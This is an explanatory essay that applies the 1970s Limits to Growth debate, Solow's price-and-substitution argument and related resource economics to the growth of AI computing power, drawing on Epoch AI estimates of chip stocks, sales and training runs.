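# Limits to Growth, Solow's substitution argument and the bottlenecks on AI compute

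## The 1972 dispute and the growth of AI compute

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a book about the effects of exponential growth in population and industry on a planet with finite resources. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it as members of a team of 17 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants, commissioned the work, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. The team built World3, a computer model that links population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources, and ran it under different assumptions. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result would be a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and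 industrial capacity. It also said that humanity could still choose a stable level of population and output, and that the chances of success would be better the earlier it started.

Robert Solow, an economist at the same university, was among the critics. He was already known for his 1950s theory of economic growth, which won him the Nobel prize in 1987. In his reply, *Is the end of the world at hand?* (1973), Solow called the collapse "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion". A model economy must collapse if it consumes a fixed stock ever faster and nothing slows consumption as the stock runs down. Solow thought that in real economies a scarce material becomes more expensive, so firms use less of it or switch to another. *Creative Computing* (1976) printed his plainest version of the argument. He guessed that if carmakers still built cars the way they had thirty years earlier, the steel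 would already have run out, "but you get substitution of materials". He also wrote that private responses might be too slow or uncoordinated, and that public agencies should then act.

Neither side wrote about AI, so applying their arguments to it means constructing the comparison. The thing that grows is now computing power ("compute"), and electricity, chips, data, money and building time could become scarce. *The Limits to Growth* presented its model runs as tendencies of a system and warned against reading them as exact forecasts. Joshua Spodek, an admirer of the book, complains in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read the book* that almost all its critics missed this. The shape of the curve, growth past a limit and then a fall, therefore carries over to AI, but the dates do not. Solow had in mind whole economies, which can take decades to swap one material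 for another. AI compute doubles in months, which leaves much less time for substitution to work.

### Training compute and installed compute

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, run on specialised processors such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the cost of these chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the development of AI and is the source of most public figures on the growth of compute.

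People use the word for two different quantities. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training one model. It breaks down like this:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

*Installed compute* is the combined capacity of all AI chips in service, whether they are training models, running experiments or answering users' requests (inference). It is a rate, like kilowatts, whereas training compute is an amount, like kilowatt-hours. Because chips vary in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a peak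 rate about 2.3 times the H100's, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance in a data centre can differ noticeably from the peak rate.

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a very small part of what the world's installed AI chips can do in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. (Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but installation takes a quarter or two.) An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a well-run job might reach 40 percent of that. On these assumptions, all the installed chips together could have trained Grok 4 in about a day, though nobody could do this in practice because the chips sit in many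 buildings and belong to many owners.

The rest of the capacity is used for other work. Even at OpenAI, which exists to build frontier models, most of the compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the remainder went to final training runs and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 research and training together took about half of OpenAI's compute and inference took the other half.

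This is why a limit on one training run does not limit the world's total compute. If no more than a million H100-equivalents could work together on one model, the largest run could grow past that point only by lasting longer. Companies could still fill new buildings with chips and use them for experiments, for customers or for many models side by side. A million H100-equivalents can handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at the same time.

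Conversely, one developer's compute could keep growing after world chip output stalled, because that developer could take a larger share. OpenAI's compute is already growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Developers can therefore still increase their share, but only up to a limit. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers start with a 20 percent share and grow a third faster than the world total, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. Soon after that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry does.

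### How fast each quantity is growing

People cite four growth series, which are easy to confuse. The rates here come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and *AI scaling*.

| Series | What it counts | Growth | A recent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Computing power of the AI chips sold in one quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 (doubling every 9 months), after about 6× in 2023 | 2 million H100-equivalents from Google's TPU line alone, third quarter of 2026 |
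| Total stock | Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 | About 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| Largest single site | Computing power in one data centre | Doubling every 7 months since August 2024 (about 3.3× a year) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, November 2026 |
| Frontier training runs | Operations used to train one language model | 5× a year since 2020 (doubling every 5.2 months) | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 |

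The drop in sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold is poor evidence of a limit. In 2023, the first rush of orders after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came just as Nvidia's H100 became available, and no market keeps growing sixfold for long. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the signs Epoch AI finds of this are not statistically significant. Epoch suggests that any slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

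The growth of the total stock is easy to misquote because some growth figures for different quantities coincide. An older Epoch AI estimate, from January 2026, had the stock growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubling every seven months. That period includes the 2023 rush, and the doubling time is the same as that of the largest single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, which is also the present growth rate of chip sales. The number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of the supercomputers' growth on a logarithmic scale. Power use and cost doubled annually.

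By that comparison, the largest sites have recently grown faster than they used to, though a data centre and a supercomputer are not quite the same unit. The faster growth may not last. In the list of planned sites that Epoch AI published in June 2026, Colossus 2 takes the record in July 2026 and holds it until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site reaches 2 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion follows at 3.7 million in January 2028, but doubling every seven months would require more than 5 million by then. Epoch AI can list only the sites it has found, and owners can expand a site or build it faster. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that could hold the record in January 2028 should be visible by now. If the list is roughly complete, slower growth will show first in the single-site record.

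The figure for training runs has the longest record but the weakest recent data, because developers now disclose very little. Its 90 percent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, and the trend amounts to about a 10,000-fold increase since 2020. Longer training, more chips and better chips all contributed. If the trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 should be about ten times bigger than Grok 4's, near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though nobody outside the companies can check this.

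### Exponential growth and how it ends

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to the amount already present. *On Limits to Growth* (1973), a note on the debate from the files of Stanford's AI laboratory, gives this definition and adds that many quantities grow this way "for a while". If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year, after *t* years it is *g*ᵗ times its starting size, and it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. For *g* = 2.5, the doubling time is about nine months.

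If chip sales start at 1 unit of computing power a year and grow 2.5-fold annually, sales over the first five years are 1, 2.5, 6.25, 15.6 and 39.1 units, for a total of 64.4. The fifth year accounts for 61 percent of that total, and the last two years together account for 85 percent. Epoch AI can therefore leave worn-out chips out of its count without much error, because old chips provide little of the computing power in a fleet growing this fast.

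A *stock limit* is a fixed total that can run out. Suppose each unit of computing power uses up one unit of some material, and the world holds 1,000 units of it. At the first year's pace, the material would last a thousand years. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, it would run out before the end of the eighth year. Exponential growth makes the size of the stock matter little, and a second deposit of the same size would last less than one more year.

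A *flow limit* caps how much producers can turn out per year, so the total can keep growing after they reach it. If the factories in the example reach their maximum in year five and keep selling 39.1 units annually, the total grows by 61 percent in year six, 38 percent in year seven and 27 percent in year eight. Growth eventually stops when old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. If each chip lasts five years, the total levels off at about 195 units, three times what it was when the factories reached their maximum. Most of what AI compute needs, above all chips and electricity, comes as a flow. Human-written text for training is the closest thing to a stock.

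"Compute growth is ending" can therefore mean that growth is slowing, so that the quantity still rises each year but by a smaller percentage, as chip sales have done since 2023. It can also mean that the quantity has reached a plateau or is declining. For installed compute, a decline would mean that owners retire or switch off chips faster than they add them. One series can also plateau while another keeps rising, as sales and the fleet do in the example. Epoch AI makes this point about a possible slowdown around 2029, arguing that even with flat spending, the stock of compute would grow for years and chips would keep improving, so there is no reason to expect a "wall".

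*The Limits to Growth* and Solow differ on how growth responds to a limit. In the book's standard case, growth continues until late, passes the level that resources can support, and turns into decline. On Solow's account, a scarce input becomes expensive well before it runs out, so growth should slow early and gradually as buyers use less of it or find substitutes. A decline would mean that substitution had failed or come too late. Slower growth alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, because any limit eventually produces it. Better evidence would be whether prices rise before the limit is reached and whether installed compute falls afterwards.

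## How the Limits to Growth model produces overshoot

World3 is a set of equations that a computer solves in small time steps from 1900 to 2100, calculating the values at each step from those at the previous one. In *Lethal Model 2*, the economist Nordhaus (1992) counted about 150 variables in the model. Only a few of them matter for the collapse in the standard run, which assumes that society continues as it had for the previous hundred years.

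### Capital, resources and delay

*The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the book's first chapter, describes the loop that drives growth in the model. Capital, meaning factories and machines, produces goods that include more factories and machines, so more capital leads to more output, more investment and still more capital. Some capital wears out each year, but capital grows exponentially as long as investment exceeds that loss. World industrial output was growing about 7 percent a year in the 1960s.

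Industry also uses up resources. World3 has a single stock for all metals and fuels, which in 1970 held enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Mining companies take the easiest deposits first, so as the stock shrinks, extraction needs more of the world's capital and leaves less for making anything else. In simplified form:

output = K(1 − f) / v

growth rate of capital = i(1 − f) / v − d

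Here K is industrial capital, v is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output, f is the share of capital used for extraction, i is the share of output reinvested, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The team's technical volume, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World* (1974), sets v at 3 and gives capital an average life of 14 years, so d is about 7 percent. It keeps f at 5 percent until 40 percent of the original resource stock is gone. After that, f rises steeply, to 20 percent when 60 percent of the stock is gone and 50 percent when 70 percent is gone.

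Suppose society always reinvests 35 percent of its output. (The share varies in World3, but a constant keeps the arithmetic simple.) Capital then grows 3.9 percent a year when f is 5 percent, stops growing when f reaches 39 percent, and shrinks 1.3 percent a year when f is 50 percent.

In the model, the share of capital needed for extraction rises late and then quickly. About 95 percent of the resources available in 1900 still remained in 1970. If resource use grew 4 percent a year from then on, about as fast as oil consumption was growing, extraction would need no larger share of capital for another 39 years. Only 12 years after that, it would need enough to stop growth. Since a machine lasts 14 years on average, much of the capital in use at the peak would have been built before that share began to rise.

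Once investment falls below depreciation in the standard run, industry shrinks. Farming and services then decline too, because they depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising, since the parents of the next generation are already alive, until lack of food and health care raises the death rate.

Meadows and colleagues attributed much of the overshoot to such delays. Some cancer-causing pollutants take up to 20 years to produce symptoms, and a population can keep growing for 70 years after fertility drops below replacement. They compared this to driving, where a slow reaction is dangerous only at high speed. If something grows at a yearly rate r and people notice the danger point D years late, it has by then grown to (1 + r)ᴰ times the danger level. At 7 percent growth and a 20-year delay, that is nearly four times.

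### The exponential index

Nobody knew the size of the resource stock, but the authors used a simple formula to show how little it matters under exponential growth.

Let R be the known reserves of a material and C this year's consumption. The static index, s = R/C, is the number of years the reserves would last if consumption never changed. If consumption grows continuously at a rate r, total use over y years is

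∫₀ʸ C eʳᵗ dt = C(eʳʸ − 1) / r

The reserves run out when this equals R. Dividing by C and solving for y gives the exponential index:

y = ln(rs + 1) / r

Chromium was the book's main example because its static index was among the longest. Known reserves were 775 million tons and mines produced 1.85 million tons a year, so s is about 420 years. Consumption was growing 2.6 percent a year, so rs + 1 is 11.9 and y = ln(11.9) / 0.026, or 95 years. With five times the reserves, rs + 1 is 55.6 and y is only 154 years. Because y depends on the logarithm of rs + 1, doubling the reserves can never add more than one doubling time of consumption, here 27 years. The same formula works for anything that people use up at an exponentially growing rate, including the stock of human-written text for training AI models.

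Meadows and colleagues calculated the index for 19 fuels and metals, including these:

| Resource | Growth in use, % a year | Static index, years | Exponential index, years | With five times the reserves, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1 | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 2.6 | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Iron | 1.8 | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Copper | 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 3.9 | 31 | 20 | 50 |
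| Gold | 4.1 | 11 | 9 | 29 |

Many readers, friendly and hostile, took these numbers for forecasts. As forecasts they failed, since the world still produces gold and oil after the periods calculated from fivefold reserves have passed. The formula is correct, but its inputs did not hold. Oil consumption grew much more slowly after the price rises of the 1970s, and companies kept finding more oil. Limits to Growth did warn that real availability would depend on ore grades, costs, technology and substitution, and it included these factors in a separate model of a chromium-like metal. In that model, the price stays low while mining technology keeps up with poorer ores, then rises slowly, then fast. Buyers economise and switch to other metals, and use follows a bell-shaped curve. The metal lasts 125 years, or 145 if the reserves are doubled.

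### Why a larger stock leads to a pollution crisis

The team also ran World3 with twice the resources. If use grows 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76, so doubling the supply adds about 16 years. Industry keeps growing during those years, and in the model every unit of output adds some pollution. In the earlier run, the resource shortage stopped industry before pollution became critical. With twice the resources, pollution overloads the environment's capacity to absorb it, food production falls and the death rate jumps. By then, the extra resources are nearly gone too.

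Further runs added one technology after another, all starting in 1975:

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so that each unit of output needs a quarter of the new resources | Pollution |
| Also a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Also twice the yield from farmland | Pollution, because industry grows fourfold and cancels the cleanup |
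| Also perfect voluntary birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

Collapse disappeared only when the team deliberately stopped growth. In one run they held population constant from 1975 and industrial capital from 1990, and added recycling, pollution control and longer-lasting equipment. The result was stable to 2100, with an average income about half that of the United States at the time of the study. Delaying similar policies until 2000 led to a much poorer outcome, because the simulated world used about as many resources in the 25 years of delay as in 125 years under the early policies.

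### What the authors claimed as prediction

Meadows and colleagues warned against reading the model's runs as exact forecasts. They gave the example of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone knows that it will slow down and fall, but nobody can say how high it will go without measurements. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and called the exact timing of events "not meaningful".

*Limits to Growth* makes two claims about the real world. It says that growth will "certainly stop within the next century" without major change, and that the system's basic behaviour is exponential growth followed by collapse. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a caveat on the same page, which says that each run is valid only up to the point at which growth ends, because people would behave differently in a decline. By the book's own account, then, the collapse that made it famous is the least trustworthy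 part of each run.

Public versions were less careful about the model's status. The Club of Rome's summary says that the earth "probably" cannot support present growth rates much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology. The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the exercise in his 1974 Nobel lecture. According to *The geo-politics of resilience*, a history of these debates, he objected that world models left no room for people in markets to do something new. *Limits to Growth* had partly conceded this in its caveat about behaviour during a decline, but it did not extend the caveat to behaviour during growth, when prices are already rising.

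### Was overshoot an assumption?

Solow attacked the model on this point, since nothing in it "tends to turn off consumption gradually and in advance". He called the models "bad science and therefore bad guides to public policy" in a passage that *Napoleon Solow and Phantom Mechanism* (Sandwichman, 2015) reproduces.

Solow was right that World3 has no price response. As resources become scarce in the model, extraction takes a larger share of capital, but this does not lead anyone to use less, because resource use per person depends only on industrial output per person, along a fixed curve. The World3 team knew how to include a price response, since their chromium model has one, and in that model use of the metal tapers off. An economy can survive one metal becoming expensive. The whole economy is in danger only if the substitutes run short as well, and World3 gets that result by putting every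 metal and fuel into one pool. This assumption is generous about substitution within the pool, where any material can replace any other at no cost, but it allows nothing outside the pool, such as sunlight, labour or better design, to take over as it empties. Sandwichman, who professes to be agnostic, calls Solow's built-in price mechanism a "fable", and Solow does assert it more than he demonstrates it in the 1973 article. In a lecture the following year, he worked out the conditions under which it can work.

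The charge is weaker against the pollution runs, because nobody owns the air and polluters pay nothing to use it. Solow agreed that markets fail here and proposed taxes on waste. In the extracts that Spodek reprints, Solow estimated that the United States spent about 1 percent of its national income on pollution control in 1970 and that an active policy would cost about 2 percent by 2000. *The Limits to Growth* reports that removing all the organic waste from the water at one sugar plant would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. The two estimates are compatible, since Solow wanted to cut emissions only to a half or a third, well short of the range where costs rise steeply. But if output keeps growing, a fixed emissions target requires ever deeper cuts per unit of output, which eventually reach that range. Twenty years later, Nordhaus wrote that economists had persuaded many people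 that technology and markets could handle resources that someone owns, but could not promise the same for the environment.

Other critics focused on technology. Allen Kneese and a colleague at the research institute Resources for the Future told the US Congress in 1973 that the authors "load their case". In the model, population, capital and pollution grew exponentially, while technology improved only in steps, if at all. Mahbub ul Haq, who later created the Human Development Index, made a similar complaint, quoted in *The geo-politics of resilience*, that the model ruled out continued rapid progress at a time when progress was dramatic. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex tested how much this mattered. They found that the results were very sensitive to a few assumptions, which they considered too pessimistic. When they added continuous technical progress to the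 parts of the model that lacked it, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

Under the exponential index, how long chromium lasts depends heavily on whether savings happen once or continue every year. A one-time cut in use to a quarter of its former level, like the model's recycling programme, extends the supply from 95 to 146 years. If users instead need 2 percent less chromium per unit of output each year, net growth in use falls from 2.6 to 0.6 percent and the supply lasts 210 years. With yearly savings of 3 percent, use declines by 0.4 percent a year. All future use then adds up to 250 years' worth at today's rate, less than the 420 years' worth available, so the supply never runs out. A small difference in the growth rate of use can therefore determine whether there is a limit at all. The critics' assumption of continuing savings is also questionable, because savings of 3 percent a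 year cannot continue forever if a piece of stainless steel needs some minimum of chromium.

In *A Response to Sussex*, the MIT team accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems" and of offering no model of their own. They were right that technical progress takes resources. Recycling plants and pollution filters need capital and energy, which a model leaves out if it simply assumes a rate of improvement. They had also argued in *The Limits to Growth* that the structure of the feedback loops matters more than the numbers, and that even large changes in the data do not alter the type of behaviour. The Sussex runs are strong evidence against this, unless adding continuous technical progress counts as changing the structure. In that case, the disputed assumption was already part of the structure.

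Dennis Meadows also defended the numbers on the grounds that the model fitted the actual trends from 1900 to 1970, according to a newspaper story that Creative Computing reprinted. But only about 5 percent of the model's resource stock was gone by 1970, and the cost of extraction does not rise until 40 percent is gone. The fit therefore tested the growth loop but hardly tested the mechanism behind the collapse. Donella Meadows was more candid in *Groping in the Dark* (1982), expressing great confidence in the qualitative conclusions but calling some of the numbers "pure guesses". She also doubted some of the structural assumptions, including the constant ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus kept in his own simplified model and considered of little importance.

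Scientists at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, took up the team's challenge to build an alternative model and published *Catastrophe or New Society?* in 1976. They argued that the limits that mattered were social and political, and that the supposed future catastrophe was already daily life for the poorer two-thirds of humanity. They used their model to find the allocation of labour and capital that would maximise life expectancy. In the model, population growth slowed as nutrition, housing, health care and education improved. The results showed that the world had the material means to meet everyone's basic needs. The model is not evidence of whether the world would do so, because it started from an egalitarian society and did not explain how one would come about. It does shift the question from how many resources exist to who controls them, which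 World3 cannot address because it treats the whole world as a single average.

### Comparisons with later data

Several researchers have since compared World3's output with what happened. In *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008), Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios. The standard run fitted best, while the scenarios with comprehensive technology and with deliberate stabilisation fitted poorly.

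Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model, using both the levels of the variables and their rates of change. The two closest scenarios were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a pollution collapse, and the run with comprehensive technology, which ends in a milder decline. This time the standard run fit less closely than either. Herrington noted that the scenarios often differed little up to 2020 and would diverge much more afterwards.

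In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the model's parameters until its output matched the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The largest adjustments were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

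None of these results is strong support for the collapse. Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first:

new odds = old odds × P(data | collapse later) / P(data | no collapse later)

A model that ends in collapse and one that levels off gently can produce the same rising curves up to the turning point. The likelihood ratio between them is then close to one, so even a good fit to the data barely changes the odds. In Herrington's comparison, two scenarios with quite different endings matched the data about equally well. Recalibration makes the problem worse, because researchers adjust the model to fit the same data they then compare it with. If each update also moves the peak a few years later, the predicted peak is never tested.

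Some of the model's turning points have now passed, and these are more informative. In the standard run of the 1974 technical volume, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015, and population peaks at 7 billion in 2030. The population figure for 2000, 6 billion, was nearly exact. But the world passed 8 billion in 2022, and both industrial output and food per person are higher now than in 2015. Nordhaus reported that in the 1992 version food per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 percent over three decades, whereas actual food per person rose over that period.

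*The Limits to Growth* disclaimed exact dates, so these misses do not refute the claim that growth will end in collapse before 2100, and Turner's close match cannot confirm it. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, had already called the existence of imminent physical limits "unproven and unprovable". "Unprovable" goes too far, because World3 has a testable mechanism. If that mechanism is right, the share of the world's capital used to extract metals and fuels should climb steeply before industrial output peaks, and buyers should fail to cut their use as costs rise. Measuring that share and that response would test the theory better than checking whether two rising curves match.

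## Solow's substitution argument and its conditions

Solow complained in 1973 that nothing in World3 makes people use less of a resource as it runs out. He explained how prices could do this, and when they would fail, in a lecture to the American Economic Association that December, published in Spanish as *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía* (Solow, 1974). In the original English, quoted in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix, 2019), he admits to having, "like everyone else, been suckered into reading The Limits to Growth". He had then looked up the economic theory of exhaustible resources and found much of it in a 1931 article by Harold Hotelling.

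### Hotelling's rule and the backstop

Oil in the ground earns its owner nothing until it is sold. The owner can pump it now and put the money in the bank, or wait for a higher price. If owners expect the profit on a barrel to grow more slowly than money in the bank, they pump more now, and today's price falls. If they expect it to grow faster, they hold back and today's price rises. The market settles only when the profit per barrel grows at the rate of interest. This is Hotelling's rule:

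p(t) − c = (p₀ − c)eʳᵗ

Here p is the market price (p₀ today), c is the cost of extracting one more unit, and r is the interest rate. Economists call p − c the net price or scarcity rent.

The market price can rise more slowly than the rent. Suppose extraction costs $10 a barrel, the rent is $2 and the interest rate is 5 percent. Oil then costs $12 today, $19 in 30 years and $50 in 60 years. Its price rises by less than 1 percent in the first year and by about 4 percent in the last. If extraction also became cheaper over time, the market price could fall for decades while the rent kept rising. Solow presumed that this had been happening with most resources.

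Buyers use less as the price rises, and producers move to costlier sources. Two mines with different costs cannot both supply the same market for long, because they sell at one price and their net prices cannot both grow at the rate of interest. The cheaper mine therefore supplies the whole market until it is empty, at which point the price is just high enough for the costlier one to open.

The sequence ends with what Nordhaus called a backstop technology. Ayres, in *Optimal Growth Paths with Exhaustible Resources*, describes it as a source whose supply becomes unlimited at some finite price. Solow's nearest example was the breeder reactor, which runs on a form of uranium that he thought would last more than a million years. Fusion or solar energy would be better still. A backstop has no scarcity rent, so its cost sets a ceiling on the price of the resource it replaces. In the example above,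 if solar energy could replace oil at $50 a barrel, it would take over after 60 years.

The ceiling influences the price long before anyone builds the backstop. Owners know that the last barrel will earn a margin of $40, and $40 in 60 years is worth $2 today at 5 percent interest. If a laboratory found a substitute costing $30, and the date of the switch stayed the same, today's margin would drop to $1 at once. World3 lacks this early response, but the response is weak, because a shortage that will eventually quadruple the price adds only $2 to it 60 years ahead.

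Solow also saw practical obstacles to substitution. Nordhaus had estimated that plants could turn coal into oil for $7 or $8 a barrel in 1970 prices. But companies could not build such plants quickly, and might not want to build them at all if oil was expensive partly because of a monopoly that could start a price war.

### Solow's doubts about markets

Hotelling's rule describes a market in equilibrium. A market might leave that equilibrium if mine owners start to expect slow price rises. They sell more ore now, the price falls, and the fall confirms their pessimism. Expectations of fast price rises can lead to hoarding in the same way. The market for mines may correct this. If investors have some idea of a deposit's future value, pessimism lowers the price of mines instead of flooding the market with ore, and buyers at the lower price can again expect a normal return. Solow, speaking during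 the Arab oil embargo, concluded that resource markets would stay close to the right path in quiet times but could react violently to news about reserves, rival materials or politics, and that recovery could take a long time.

For a market to allocate the resource properly over time, it would need contracts for delivery in every year until the resource is gone, and such contracts do not exist. Without them, prices can follow Hotelling's rule from one year to the next and still be wrong. If today's price is too low, the resource will run out while people are still willing to pay for more, even if the price rises at exactly the right rate. Speculators could correct the error by buying now to sell later, which would raise today's price, but they would have to foresee the shortage.

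Solow suspected that owners also sell too early. They pay tax on investment income and risk losses, such as losing the mine, that are not losses to society as a whole. Both push market interest rates above the rate at which he thought society should discount the future. He did not trust politicians to be more far-sighted, since they look only to the next election. He preferred limited measures, such as a tax on resource use that falls over time and so rewards owners for waiting, much longer futures contracts, and a government programme to publish information on reserves, technology and demand.

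### When consumption can last for ever

The second half of the lecture is about the whole economy. Solow expected resource-saving inventions to continue, but he left technical progress out of his main case to see what substitution could do alone. He said that "exhaustion is just an event, not a catastrophe" if labour and capital can easily replace resources, but that "catastrophe is unavoidable" if output per unit of resource has a ceiling not far above its present level. He saw a wide range of cases between these extremes that were still open.

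His result for a constant population has two conditions:

1. The elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is at least one.
2. Output responds more to a 1 percent increase in capital than to a 1 percent increase in resources.

If both hold, some constant level of consumption can last for ever on a finite stock, and the more capital the economy starts with, the higher that level is. Solow's verdict if either fails was that the highest level that can last for ever is zero. (Strictly, the second condition matters only when the elasticity is exactly one. With a higher elasticity, production can continue with no resources at all.)

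At an elasticity of one, economists usually write output as

Q = KᵅRᵝLᵞ

where K is capital, R is the resource used per year, L is labour, and the exponents add up to one. Suppose labour and output stay constant. As capital grows, resource use can then shrink in proportion to K^(−α/β). If society adds the same amount of capital every year, all future resource use adds up to a finite total only when α is greater than β.

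Nordhaus put α at about 0.2 and β at about 0.1, so α/β is about 2. If capital grows each year by 2 percent of its initial level, it doubles in 50 years, and resource use falls to a quarter. All future use adds up to 50 years' worth at the initial rate, so a stock with a static index of 50 years would never run out. If α and β were equal, total use would be infinite, and any finite stock would run out.

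Solow's argument works only if capital does not wear out. In his model, all output that people do not consume adds to the capital stock. If a fixed percentage of capital wore out each year, a growing stock of machines would need ever more output for replacements, which the economy could not produce from dwindling resources without technical progress.

Even slow progress makes a large difference. Joseph Stiglitz, who published a similar model in 1974, found that consumption per head can stay constant while population grows at a rate n, provided that

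n < λ/β

where λ is the yearly rate of technical progress. With β at 0.1, progress of 0.2 percent a year can support population growth of almost 2 percent. Nordhaus made a similar calculation with a fixed supply of land and population growth of 1 percent. Living standards kept rising if technical progress exceeded 0.25 percent a year, and in developed countries it had historically been 1 to 2 percent. Both calculations assume an elasticity of one.

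### How much capital replaces half the resource?

The constant-elasticity production function makes it possible to compare different elasticities. With equal weights on capital and the resource, it is

output = (½Kᵃ + ½Rᵃ)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^½ × R^½. Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Suppose the resource is then halved and output has to stay the same.

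At σ = 2, a is ½, so ½√K + ½√0.5 must equal 1. That gives √K = 1.293 and K = 1.67. At σ = 1, K × 0.5 must equal 1, so K = 2. At σ = 0.5, a is −1, so 1/K + 1/R must equal 2. With R at one half, 1/K would have to be zero, so extra capital brings output ever closer to its old level, but no finite amount fully restores it.

| Resource left | Capital needed at σ = 2 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
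| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2.00 | No finite amount |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4.00 | No finite amount |
| 10% | 2.84 | 10.00 | No finite amount |

The first row shows why the elasticity is hard to measure. When the resource shrinks by 10 percent, the economy needs 11 to 13 percent more capital whichever elasticity is correct. How an economy coped with mild shortages may therefore be no guide to how it would cope with a severe one. The same problem arises in AI research, where the elasticity determines how far researchers can substitute for compute.

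Spending on the resource is a better clue. If the resource is halved while capital stays at 1, and each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the resource's share of total income falls from 50 percent to 41 percent at σ = 2, stays at 50 percent at σ = 1 and rises to 67 percent at σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of income as it becomes scarcer. Nordhaus showed that in the limit this share approaches 100 percent and, without technical progress, the economy shrinks as fast as the supply of the resource. Although a critic of World3, he accepted that perfect markets would not help in that case, writing that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

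### Are capital and resources complements?

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wanted his field to take account of the laws of thermodynamics, rejected the production function itself. He argued that in any real process, workers and machines turn materials and energy into products. Better machines can reduce waste, but they cannot replace the materials and energy. In his view, capital and resources are complements, and production requires a minimum amount of energy and matter.

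Georgescu-Roegen's model for such a minimum was the heat engine. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and releases it at T₀ can turn at most (T₁ − T₀)/T₁ of the heat into work. Between 900 and 300 kelvin the limit is two thirds, however much money is spent on the engine. He extended this idea to technology in general. Couix points out that this extension needs more argument than he gave, because the energy used to pump oil, for example, does not become oil.

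Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, revived the attack in 1997 with the example of a cake. He wrote that in the Solow and Stiglitz version of production, a cook could make a cake a thousand times larger from the same flour, sugar and eggs, just by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens. Since matter is conserved, a cake cannot weigh more than its ingredients.

Stiglitz replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not in physical units, and that the models were meant to cover only the next 50 to 60 years. Solow answered that the entropy law, by which usable energy runs down, was "of no immediate practical importance" for modelling such a brief moment in the life of the universe. Daly responded that the same law prevents anyone from burning a lump of coal twice.

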